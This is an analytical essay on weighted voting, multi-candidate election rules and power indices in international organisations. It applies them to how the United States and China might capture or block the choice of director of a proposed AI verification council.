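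China already has a veto of this kind at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded and which the United States has not joined. Under the bank's Articles of Agreement, electing a president takes two-thirds of all the governors, representing at least three-quarters of the total votes. China has about 26% of the votes, so no candidate can win without it. Removing a president takes the same majority, so China can also block a removal. Both of the bank's presidents so far have been Chinese. The veto does not fully explain this, because to elect them China also needed another 49% of the votes and enough other governors to reach two-thirds.

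If an AI treaty copied the bank's rule but weighted votes by the UN scale, China would have 20.004% of the votes and lose the veto. The United States would not have a veto either, but it could block decisions with Britain alone, since the two would together hold 26.0%. China would need about five more percentage points to block decisions, which it could get from thirteen members of WAICO together but not from any one of them. If votes were weighted by the peacekeeping rates, the United States would have a veto and China would not.

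## Elections with three or more candidates

The calculations so far have treated the director's election as a yes-or-no vote on one name. That fits a vote to remove the director or to confirm a single nominee. In 2024, for example, Kristalina Georgieva was the only candidate for Managing Director of the IMF, and the Executive Board gave her a second term by consensus (IMF 2024). But when several candidates run, a state can also affect the result by helping to decide who drops out, and the yes-or-no indices do not measure this.

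The IAEA's 2019 election is a good example. In the first ballot, Rafael Grossi of Argentina won 15 votes, Cornel Feruta of Romania 14 and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso 5 (IAEA 2019). The Board dropped Zerbo and voted again, and Feruta then led by 17 to 16. If the candidate with the most votes had won outright, Grossi would have won on the first ballot. If the second ballot had been a runoff decided by a majority of votes cast, Feruta would have won. The Board required two-thirds, so it kept voting. Grossi led by 20 to 14 in a later ballot and won the last one by 24 to 10. Governments knew that a one-vote lead would not decide the election, so some might have voted differently under another rule.

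### Five rules and five winners

Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, describe a hiring committee of three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes. The groups could just as well be a US-aligned, a Chinese-aligned and an unaligned group choosing a director from five candidates:

| Group | Votes | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| US-aligned | 6 | A, D, E, C, B |
| Chinese-aligned | 5 | B, C, D, E, A |
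| Unaligned | 3 | C, E, D, B, A |

If each group votes according to its ranking, five common rules elect five different people:

| Rule | How it works | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first choices wins | A | 6 votes, against 5 for B and 3 for C |
| Runoff | If nobody has a majority, the top two meet in a second ballot | B | beats A by 8 to 6 |
| Pairwise comparison | Every candidate meets every other, and the one with the most victories wins | C | beats B by 9 to 5 and the others by 8 to 6 |
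| Borda count | A first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, and so on down to 0 | D | 34 points, against 33 for C |
| Approval voting | Voters mark every candidate they find acceptable | E | 9 votes, against 8 for C |

The approval result assumes that the US-aligned group accepts A, D and E, the Chinese-aligned group accepts B and C, and the unaligned group accepts C and E. If the unaligned group accepted only C, C would win.

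Suppose the winner then needed two-thirds of the votes, or ten of the fourteen, to take office. The US-aligned and Chinese-aligned groups would each have a veto, since neither could reach ten with the unaligned group alone. A yes-or-no index would give the same figures for that final vote whether the nominee was the US-aligned group's favourite, as under plurality, or the candidate it likes least, as under the runoff rule.

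The groups could also do better by voting tactically. Under plurality, the Chinese-aligned group could switch from B to C, who would beat A by 8 to 6. Under the runoff rule, the US-aligned group could vote for D in the first ballot, and D would then beat B in the second by 9 to 5. The Chinese-aligned group could respond by voting for C in the first ballot, which would give C an immediate majority. Under the Borda count, the unaligned group could elect C by ranking D below B. Governments that take straw polls would notice many of these opportunities, so the result of a real election would probably depend less on the rule than it does in this example.

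### How often one ranking changes the winner

Kurz and colleagues generalise the idea of a swing to any number of candidates. Their method has four steps:

1. Give every voter a random ranking of the candidates and find the winner under the chosen rule.
2. Replace one voter's ranking with a different one, keep the others fixed, and find the winner again.
3. Repeat this for every combination of rankings and every possible replacement, or for a large random sample, and record how often the winner changes.
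4. Divide by the figure for a dictator, a voter whose first choice always wins.

The last step is necessary because even a dictator's ranking can change without changing the winner. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so each has five replacements, and one of the five keeps the same first choice. A dictator therefore changes the winner four times in five. In general, with *m* candidates,

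influence = share of replacements that change the winner × (*m*! − 1) / (*m*! − (*m* − 1)!)

With two candidates, the only possible replacement is the reversed vote, and the fraction equals 1. Reversing the vote changes the winner exactly when the voter has a swing. If the voters' rankings are independent and all equally likely, the share of cases in which the voter has a swing is the absolute Banzhaf index.

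The Shapley–Shubik index follows from a different way of drawing the rankings. An urn starts with one ball for each possible ranking. Each voter in turn draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns it with an extra ball of the same kind. The extra balls make voters more likely to agree. With two candidates, every total number of supporters is equally likely, so a particular set of *s* supporters among *n* voters has a probability of *s*! × (*n* − *s*)! / (*n* + 1)!. If *s* of the other voters support a candidate, a voter with a swing can either oppose the candidate, leaving *s* supporters, or join them, making *s* + 1. The probabilities of these two outcomes add up to *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!, which is the weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula for a coalition of *s* + 1 members.

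In a majority vote between two candidates, any two of the groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes can win, so all three have equal power. With more candidates and independent rankings, this is no longer true under most rules:

| Candidates and rule | US-aligned (6) | Chinese-aligned (5) | Unaligned (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, any of these rules | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Three, plurality | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
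| Three, runoff | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Three, pairwise comparison | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Three, Borda count | 0.681 | 0.597 | 0.361 |
| Five, plurality | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.320 |

Under plurality, the US-aligned group's favourite wins unless the other two groups share a different first choice, so the US-aligned group decides the outcome exactly when the other two disagree. With *m* candidates, two independent groups agree with probability 1/*m*, so the US-aligned group's influence is 1 − 1/*m*. The largest group therefore gains influence as candidates are added, and has a reason to encourage more of them to stand, as long as they take votes from its rivals.

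Pairwise comparison keeps the three groups equal in influence. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) prove in *Weighted Committee Games* that under this rule, two sets of weights that are equivalent with two candidates remain equivalent with any number. The Borda count depends much more on how many votes each group has. In this example it also brings shares of influence closest to shares of votes, which might appeal to drafters who want influence to match voting weight. They would have to accept that a group can gain by misreporting its third and fourth choices, as the unaligned group could above.

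All these rules always elect someone, but a council that requires ten votes may elect no one. An analyst could add "no director" as a candidate, but random rankings would then place an empty office as high, on average, as any person. The method also counts every change in a voter's ranking that changes the winner, even if the voter likes the new winner less.

### The IMF's Managing Director

The IMF's Executive Board chooses the Managing Director by weighted vote. If there are more than three candidates, it first shortlists three. According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Managing Director (MD) Selection* (2024), the Board aims for consensus at both stages but can decide by a majority of the votes cast. Three candidates can split the vote so that none has a majority. Kurz and colleagues asked the IMF what would happen then but got no answer, so they calculated each director's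 influence under plurality, a runoff and pairwise comparison. The 24 directors at the time could rank three candidates in more than 4.7 × 10¹⁸ combinations, so the researchers used random samples.

*Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director* (Mayer and Napel, 2020) used the same three rules and independent random rankings to measure success, meaning how highly a director ranks the winner. A director scores 1 if its first choice wins, ½ if its second choice wins and 0 if its third choice wins. The table gives the results of both studies for the United States, with 16.47% of the votes, and China, with 6.07%. The last row follows from Mayer and Napel's other figures.

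| United States / China | Plurality | Runoff | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, independent rankings | 0.703 / 0.197 | 0.665 / 0.221 | 0.679 / 0.214 |
| Influence, rankings drawn from the urn | 0.352 / 0.111 | 0.362 / 0.123 | 0.365 / 0.121 |
| Average success | 0.823 / 0.579 | 0.799 / 0.591 | 0.811 / 0.589 |
| First choice wins | 76.4% / 43.8% | 72.0% / 43.6% | 71.1% / 42.8% |
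| Last choice wins | 11.8% / 28.1% | 12.3% / 25.5% | 8.9% / 25.0% |

If directors rank the candidates independently, the United States has its greatest influence and highest average success under plurality. All the other directors do better under pairwise comparison than under plurality, and best under a runoff. For 20 of the 24 directors, the choice of rule affects influence more than the redistribution of votes that took effect in 2016 after years of dispute. China is one of the four exceptions, because its share of the votes rose from 3.8% to 6.07%.

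Plurality favors the United States in the first row, but this advantage is uncertain because it disappears when the rankings come from the urn, where directors tend to agree. American influence then halves and is lowest under plurality. The other 23 directors still have more influence under a runoff than under any other rule. China therefore has a firmer reason to ask for a runoff instead of plurality than the United States has to resist one.

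The last row matters most to a government that mainly wants to keep a hostile candidate out. Both countries are most likely to get their first choice under plurality and least likely to get their last choice under pairwise comparison. For the United States, switching from plurality to pairwise comparison would lower the chance of its favourite winning by about five percentage points and the chance of its least favourite winning by about three. It might accept that trade when choosing the head of an inspectorate, even if it would refuse it when choosing the head of a lender.

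Neither study predicts how the IMF will choose. Mayer and Napel note that every Managing Director has been a European whom governments selected beforehand in informal talks with the United States. They argue that the formal rules shape this bargaining, because each side knows how a vote would go. This is plausible when there are several serious candidates. In 2024 there was only one, so other governments must have used any influence they had before nominations closed.

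### Shortlists and eliminations

Whoever draws up the shortlist can exclude a candidate who would have won the final vote. Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) say in *Shortlisting* that organisations often shortlist candidates, but researchers have done little systematic work on the subject. KEI's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026) lists seven candidates to lead the World Health Organization (WHO). Early in 2027, the 34 governments on its Executive Board will reduce them to three at most, and the assembly of all members will choose from those. China has a candidate, Li Song, and a seat on the Board, where the United States has no seat.

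An older WHO paper describes how the Board would cut a long list of candidates to five. The Board would hold repeated secret ballots, and after each one drop the candidate with the fewest votes and anyone with less than 10%. With 34 ballot papers, a candidate needs at least four votes to survive a round, and is still dropped with four if everyone else has more.

In the five-four-six council, the shortlisting rule could decide whether China has a candidate on the shortlist. If each state votes for one candidate and the top three are shortlisted, four votes guarantee a place, because three rivals would need at least twelve votes to tie and only eleven are left. Each bloc can therefore shortlist a candidate without help. If the council instead adopts the whole list by simple majority, the US bloc and three unaligned states can exclude every candidate China likes. China might still be able to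 block the final appointment, but it could not add a candidate it prefers to the list.

Dropping the candidate with the fewest votes after each ballot creates another problem. Suppose an American candidate has seven votes, a Chinese candidate five, and a compromise candidate, whom both blocs rank second, three. The council drops the compromise candidate. The American candidate now needs all three freed votes to reach ten, and the Chinese candidate cannot reach ten without some of the American candidate's supporters. If the three votes split, the council has no director and has eliminated the one person both blocs might have accepted. Dropping the candidate whom the most states ranked last would have kept the compromise candidate in. The US bloc's five votes would count against the Chinese candidate and the Chinese bloc's four against the American candidate, while at most three unaligned states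 could have ranked the compromise candidate last.

Candidates can also withdraw under pressure from governments. The UN Security Council has been holding straw polls to choose the next Secretary-General. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gives leaked results from 30 November, in which Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven members in favour and four against, while the next two candidates had eight in favour each. Two of the four members against her were permanent members, which could veto her. Two permanent members had also opposed her ten days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). After that earlier poll, Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, reported that the American ambassador had urged candidates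 without enough support to "step aside". The September draft requires ten votes and allows no vetoes, so eleven supporters would have been enough to elect Grynspan under its rule.

The form of the ballot can matter even when only one candidate remains. In the IAEA's 2009 election, according to World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009), Yukiya Amano of Japan led Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa by 23 votes to 12 in three consecutive ballots, one vote short of two-thirds each time. The Board then held a yes-or-no vote on Amano alone. He again received 23 votes, but one member abstained, and 23 was enough for two-thirds of the remaining 34.

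## Testing the numbers against how states behave

In 2009 a single abstention gave Yukiya Amano the two-thirds majority he needed to become head of the IAEA. No power index could have predicted that abstention, because an index depends only on the voting rule. Critics have argued since the 1990s that this makes the indices misleading. Most of that dispute was about the European Union, but some of the objections are stronger for an AI verification body, where everyone already knows who the main rivals would be.

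### Preferences and nominations

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argue in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that the indices either ignore what voters want or include it in ways that produce unstable results. They also argue that the indices cannot represent the power to set the agenda, which in European lawmaking belongs to different institutions under different procedures.

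The fifteen-seat council shows how much the second objection can matter. Suppose its members hold positions 1 to 15 on a scale of how strictly they want the director to treat China, and an acting director is at position 2. Each state votes for a nominee who is closer to its own position than the acting director is, and a nominee needs ten votes. If only the state at 15 may nominate, it can install someone at position 9, because states 6 to 15 are all closer to 9 than to 2. If only the state at 1 may nominate, it cannot win approval for anyone it prefers, so the acting director stays. The director's position differs by seven places between the two cases, although every state has an absolute Banzhaf index of 0.122 in both.

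Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that nobody should design a constitution around the voters' current preferences, which change with every government. They treat a state's power under the voting rule alone as a benchmark, and its actual power as that benchmark plus the effects of preferences and alliances. They also point out that an analyst can represent a complicated procedure by combining several voting games into one. This works when one body recommends a director and another confirms the choice, but not for the nomination in the example, because voters in a combined game still vote yes or no on a name that somebody else has chosen.

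They have a better argument in a measure that three other researchers had proposed as a replacement for the indices. It does include preferences. If *D* is the average distance between a voter's preferred outcome and the actual one, and *D*₀ is the same distance for someone without a vote, the voter's power is

(*D*₀ − *D*) / *D*₀

Felsenthal and Machover prove that if preferences are independent and spread evenly over a perfectly symmetrical range of outcomes, the preference-based measure equals the absolute Banzhaf index multiplied by the same constant for every voter. A preference-based measure therefore reduces to the Banzhaf index when the analyst knows nothing about preferences.

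In their reply, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis argue that ignorance can be modelled in more than one way. The indices' defenders treat all possibilities as equally likely, so their conclusions depend on how they divide those possibilities up. For example, the fifteen-seat council passes 15.1% of proposals if all voting patterns are equally likely, but 37.5% if all totals of yes votes are equally likely.

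The size of the error depends on the procedure. Napel and Widgrén (2011), in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, compared index results with a model of the EU's consultation procedure in which every participant acts strategically. Napel concludes that the indices gave rather good first approximations. Such approximations may be enough for choosing between thresholds, but they would be a poor basis for advice on a contest in which Washington or Beijing controlled the nominations.

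### Design and prediction

The economist Max Albert objected in 2003 that the theory of power indices contains no claims that evidence could refute. He considered it a branch of probability theory that political scientists could safely ignore.

In *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, Leech (2003) replies that some findings are plain facts about a voting rule. One of his examples is a group of eight countries that shared a director at the IMF. Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela had 26,841, Mexico had 26,108, and five Central American countries had 9,301 between them. A majority required 46,495. Any two of the three large members could reach it, but one large member and all five small ones could not. The three large members were therefore equally powerful and the five small ones had no power, whatever anyone wanted or expected. Similarly, the power that a veto gives a member of an AI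 council follows from the voting rule, whatever the members want or expect.

For everything else, Leech argues that people designing a rule should use indices that ignore behaviour, while people explaining decisions should use indices built from it. He separates the two because, if designers adjusted votes for known friendships, France would get fewer votes for tending to agree with Germany, and Britain would get more for tending not to. An AI treaty written that way would give Britain fewer votes because of its alliance with the United States.

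The indices have also passed at least one test. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people holding blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms. The researchers chose participants to remove other political forces, leaving mainly the trading of votes. Two standard indices reflected the power that participants had, while other indices and simple shares of the votes did not. An index can therefore describe bargaining among strangers who have only votes to offer, but those conditions are very different from a meeting of fifteen governments.

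Voting power indices are justified for some purposes when a rule is designed before anyone knows the voters' preferences. Designers can use them to check whether a member's vote can ever matter, how a higher threshold changes the balance between the power to block and the power to appoint, and whether two elected members with the same formal rights have the same power. This justification applies well to the elected seats of an AI council, since nobody knows who will hold them in 2035.

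The defence doesn't cover forecasting who would win an election, how often the council would deadlock, or how easily a particular government could capture the post. It is also weak when applied to the rivalry between the United States and China, because the designers would know about it from the start.

### Coin flips and election results

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption that people vote as if by independent coin flips in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If they do, large electorates should split almost evenly, and the winner's percentage margin should shrink with the square root of the number of voters. California cast 38 times as many votes as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so its results should vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's.

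One study took the winning margin, as a share of the vote, in every state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and modeled it as proportional to the number of voters raised to an exponent. The exponent would be −0.5 if people voted by coin flip and 0 if the margin were unrelated to the number of voters. The best fit was −0.16. The study repeated the test on elections to American state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and on European national elections from 1950 to 1998, and in every case the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

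A simulation suggested why. It shifted each year's results so that the two parties tied nationally, then randomly shuffled congressional districts to build imaginary states. This removed the national and regional swings that move many voters in the same direction, and the fitted exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if every voter flipped a coin.

Leech argued that counting every combination of votes equally follows from each voter's right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally doesn't require counting all combinations equally. A model can give every voter the same chance of voting yes and still make neighbours more likely to vote alike. Gelman and colleagues accept rules that ignore passing political preferences, but they think a general rule should fit the world on average.

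The fitted powers come from data on millions of citizens, so we can infer little from them about a council of fifteen. Common swings still matter in such a council, and they matter much more in a conference of all states, where states voting by coin flip would almost never reach a two-thirds majority. Yet of the states voting yes or no, 87% supported Bustani's removal and 98% supported the UN's scientific panel on AI.

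### Replacing coin flips with observed votes

Hosli and colleagues' study of the UN Security Council shows how to include states' real behaviour in the calculation. They took the correlations between the permanent members' votes from General Assembly records up to 2002, counting abstentions as votes against. Many probability distributions over the 32 ways five states can vote would fit these correlations, so they chose the one closest to independent coin flips.

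The Security Council's probability of passing a resolution fell from 2.59% to 2.51%. For the 24-member version that a UN panel proposed in 2004, it fell from 2.11% to 2.09%. These small drops offer limited reassurance, because every state was still assumed to vote yes half the time. The researchers note that votes against a proposal are rare in the Security Council, partly because members seldom vote on one that is likely to fail. If all fifteen members voted yes independently with a probability of 0.8, the council would pass 33% of proposals, so how likely states are to vote yes can affect the result far more than which states agree with each other.

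The correlations are also a reason to be cautious about assuming fixed blocs. If two states each vote yes half the time and their votes have a correlation of *r*, they vote alike with probability (1 + *r*)/2. That gives 81% for the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 55% for Russia and China, barely more than chance. The figure for Russia and China is about the same for the years after 1990 alone. The data end before the two began casting joint vetoes over Myanmar and Syria, so they are probably closer now, but a model that always puts them in the same bloc has to rely on more recent evidence. The United States and China moved apart. Their correlation was close to zero before 1990 and −0.50 afterwards, so an analyst working in 1989 would have missed the most important rivalry in the AI council.

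Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski (2018), in *Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences*, tried something similar for the Council of the European Union and also changed the assumed probability that members vote yes. With 27 members there were 351 pairs to estimate, so they sorted governments into blocs by the political family of the prime minister's party. Members of the council usually seek consensus and vote with the majority. When the model reflects this, the council looks much more capable of reaching decisions than when the model treats each vote as a coin flip.

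Studies disagree on whether observed behaviour changes each country's share of power. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) built three versions of the Banzhaf index from evidence about the EU and found that the averages of these versions converged towards the ordinary index. They infer that there is no stable ordering of countries or issues. Badinger, Mühlböck and colleagues (2014), in *Theoretical vs. empirical power indices*, used Council votes from 1993 to 2011 to place 27 member states on a single political scale. When states voted individually, their power often differed significantly from what the voting rule alone implied. As the researchers grouped states into larger blocs, the differences faded for the Banzhaf index but not for the Shapley–Shubik index.

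Both results make sense if alliances vary by issue, such as between fisheries and farm subsidies, and the differences average out over many votes. The election of an AI director comes once every four years and would probably divide the same two powers each time. In that case, averaging over issues would do little to justify using the ordinary index.

### When the two blocs oppose each other

With so few relevant votes to learn from, it is more practical to change the assumptions and see which results still hold. Suppose each bloc in the five-four-six council opposes the other's candidate, and each of the six unaligned states independently backs one of the two. To reach ten votes, the American candidate needs five of the unaligned states and the Chinese candidate needs all six.

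| Chance that each unaligned state backs the US candidate | US candidate wins | Chinese candidate wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 11.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| 0.6 | 23.3% | 0.4% | 76.3% |
| 0.7 | 42.0% | 0.1% | 57.9% |
| 0.8 | 65.5% | under 0.1% | 34.5% |

When the chance that an unaligned state supports the American candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average number of unaligned supporters rises only from 3 to 4.2, but the candidate becomes almost four times as likely to win. A high threshold makes the outcome sensitive to small changes in support. The baseline indices don't change, because they depend only on the seats and the voting rule.

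The analyst may not know which way the unaligned states lean. Suppose each state's chance of backing the American candidate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, depending on an event that affects all six, such as a scandal about one of the candidates. Each state still backs the American candidate half the time, but the American candidate now wins 22% of the time instead of 11%, and the Chinese candidate wins 6% instead of 2%. A shared swing like this, which Gelman and colleagues found in elections, makes large majorities more likely for either side.

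Changing the blocs or the attendance has effects of a similar size. The columns below give the American candidate's chance of reaching the required majority:

| Change to the five-four-six council | Unaligned states evenly divided (0.5) | Unaligned states lean to the US (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 42% |
| An unaligned seat goes to an American ally | 19% | 53% |
| An unaligned seat goes to a Chinese ally | 3% | 17% |
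| An elected Chinese ally becomes unaligned | 23% | 65% |
| France abstains | 2% | 12% |
| Each unaligned state abstains a quarter of the time, and ten votes are needed | 3% | 13% |
| The same, but two-thirds of the votes cast are enough | 7% | 25% |
| The six unaligned states agree to vote together | 50% | 70% |

Two of these rows matter to American negotiators. If France abstains, as it did over Bustani, the United States needs every unaligned state. The September draft also leaves unclear which total the two-thirds refers to. Counting only yes and no votes roughly doubles the American candidate's chances when some unaligned states abstain. It doesn't help the Chinese candidate, who faces five American votes and needs at least two yes votes for every no, so all six unaligned states must still vote yes to reach ten.

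The American power to block is less secure than its index of 0.972 suggests. If the six unaligned states agreed to vote together and were equally likely to back either side, a Chinese candidate would win half the time.

### Checks to run before publishing a figure

An analyst can do all of this in an afternoon, and any published figure for capture or blocking should come with the results of four checks:

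1. *Blocs.* Move one state at a time into and out of each bloc, and let one ally defect.
2. *Leanings.* Try several probabilities that an unaligned state will back each side, and include a case in which the unaligned states move together.
3. *Attendance.* Let some states abstain or stay away, and calculate the result for each plausible reading of the threshold.
4. *Index.* Calculate at least one other measure and see whether the order of the voters changes.

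The fourth check can produce large differences. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, reports that a permanent member of the Security Council has about 100 times the power of an elected one by the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times by the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times by the Deegan–Packel index. The Deegan–Packel index is calculated only from winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, with each coalition equally likely and the credit divided equally among its members. Every such coalition in the Security Council has all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones. A permanent member therefore belongs to all of them and an elected member to 40%, which gives the ratio of 2.5.

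In the five-four-six council, all three indices rank the US bloc first, the Chinese bloc second and the unaligned states last. They give the US bloc between 1.2 and 1.5 times the power of the Chinese bloc. The US bloc has 2.3 times the power of a single unaligned state by the Deegan–Packel index and 9.9 times by the Banzhaf index. An analyst could safely publish the ranking and the modest American lead over China, but not any one ratio between a bloc and an unaligned state.

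Ranges from the first three checks show how uncertain a result is, because only one set of facts about blocs, leanings and attendance will turn out to be true. The indices give different results because each correctly measures a different thing, so the range across them does not show uncertainty, and their average would have no meaning.

For the American candidate in a contested election, the figure is therefore best given as a range of roughly 2% to 70%, depending mostly on whether the unaligned states act together. A delegation would learn more from asking whether the Group of 77 intended to take a common position than from calculating the figure more precisely.

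### Influence that leaves no trace in the votes

Many international bodies rarely vote. Members work out who would win, and the likely losers settle for what they can get. The voting rule still affects the outcome, but the record shows only agreement. In 2004 France drafted a Security Council resolution on children in armed conflict that relied on a list of affected places including Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and the United Kingdom objected in private, the drafters replaced "armed conflicts" with "situations of concern", and the council adopted the text unanimously. Céline Nahory of the Global Policy Forum called this sort of pressure the "hidden veto". A researcher who estimated alignments from the recorded vote would miss the disagreement and find all fifteen members aligned.

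A powerful state can also bypass the voters. The political scientist Randall Stone, who studied the IMF, argued in 2011 that international organisations run on formal rules in ordinary times and informal ones when the leading state thinks its vital interests are at stake. That state then intervenes with the organisation's management, and the other members tolerate this because they want the state to remain involved. At the IMF, the United States can influence the terms of a loan before the Executive Board sees it, although it has only about a sixth of the votes and no veto over ordinary lending.

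If Stone is right, the director of an AI inspectorate could be independent by every index and still be informally influenced by Washington or Beijing over a particular data centre. Informal control also makes winning the election matter less, since a government that can influence the staff doesn't need its own candidate. However, the IMF has one leading state, while an inspectorate with two would have each watching for the other's interference, with little reason to tolerate it.

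Governments can reward voters with benefits from outside the organisation, such as aid. Besides the 59% rise in American aid to countries that join the Security Council, Kuziemko and Werker found an 8% rise in aid from the UN. The American increase is larger in years with major diplomatic events, and it starts and stops with the country's term. This timing is good evidence that donors are paying for the seat rather than for some lasting quality of the country. Hosli and colleagues also cite two studies by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, which found that temporary members were more likely to get World Bank projects, though not larger loans, and took part in more IMF programmes with fewer conditions attached.

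None of these studies shows a government selling a particular vote. A donor might be buying goodwill for two years, or rewarding a state that already agreed with it. Either would cast doubt on the assumption that unaligned states on an AI council would vote independently.

*Money and membership.* A large contributor can also threaten to stop paying, as the United States reportedly did before the vote on Bustani, or to leave. The threat to leave has become more believable. Donald Trump ordered American withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2025, and the United States left on 22 January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. In July 2025 his administration announced that the country would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international organisations, including the UN's climate convention. The list left out the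 IAEA and the OPCW, which suggests Washington values inspectorates more than most other bodies.

An analyst can include exit threats by treating them as vetoes. The five-four-six council has 71 winning coalitions, of which seven exclude the Chinese bloc and one excludes the US bloc. If both powers could credibly threaten to quit over a hostile director, those eight would be too dangerous to use. The remaining 63 all include both blocs, so each bloc would have a blocking power of 1, and the council's power to act would fall from 0.277 to 0.246. The two-thirds rule would then work almost like a rule requiring both American and Chinese consent.

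A threat to leave is only credible if the country would lose less by leaving than by staying. A country that left an AI agreement would lose its inspectors' access to its rival's data centres, and the rival would be free to build whatever it liked. Leaving the WHO involved no comparable loss. A government might still quit over a director it believed was passing its secrets to the other side, but probably not over one who was merely unsympathetic.

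### Outside votes as a price

The number of outside votes a bloc needs is a rough measure of how hard it is for that bloc to capture the directorship. In the five-four-six council, an American candidate whom China opposes needs three unaligned votes under a simple majority and five under a two-thirds rule. If each vote takes about the same effort to win, the higher threshold increases the effort needed by two-thirds.

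Kuziemko and Werker's results suggest roughly what a vote might cost. They estimate that a typical developing country on the Security Council receives about $16 million a year in extra American aid, and about $45 million in years with major diplomatic events. At $45 million a vote, the five votes would cost $225 million and China's six $270 million. Both sums are far less than the cost of the largest AI data centres, so the price of votes alone would not deter either government.

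This estimate is too high if some states would have supported the candidate anyway. The American candidate falls short by an average of two votes when the unaligned states are evenly divided, and by 0.9 when they lean to the United States with a probability of 0.7. The Chinese candidate falls short by an average of three votes in the first case and 4.2 in the second. An analyst estimating a price should therefore report both the shortfall and the full number of votes.

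Buying votes costs more when a rival is also buying. Suppose the unaligned states care only about money, and China will spend up to $100 million to stop the American candidate after seeing what the United States has offered. If the United States buys exactly five votes, China needs to win back only one, so the United States must pay each state $100 million, or $500 million in all. If it buys all six, China must win back two, so the United States needs to pay each state only $50 million, or $300 million in all. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in 1996 that buying a larger majority than necessary can be cheaper for this reason.

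China cannot lose any of the six outside votes it needs. The United States could defeat a Chinese candidate by winning back one of them, so China would have to pay all six states $100 million each. China would then pay twice as much as the United States, although it needs only one more outside vote. Counting the outside votes each side needs therefore understates the larger bloc's advantage when both sides are bidding.

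The estimate fails altogether in several situations. If a rival holds a veto, no number of other votes can replace its consent. In a secret ballot, a buyer cannot tell whether a state voted as agreed. Japan or Brazil would not sell a vote for development aid. A caucus that votes together would negotiate one large price instead of six small ones. The count also covers only states that already have seats, and a government planning ahead might find it cheaper to help friendly states win election to the council.
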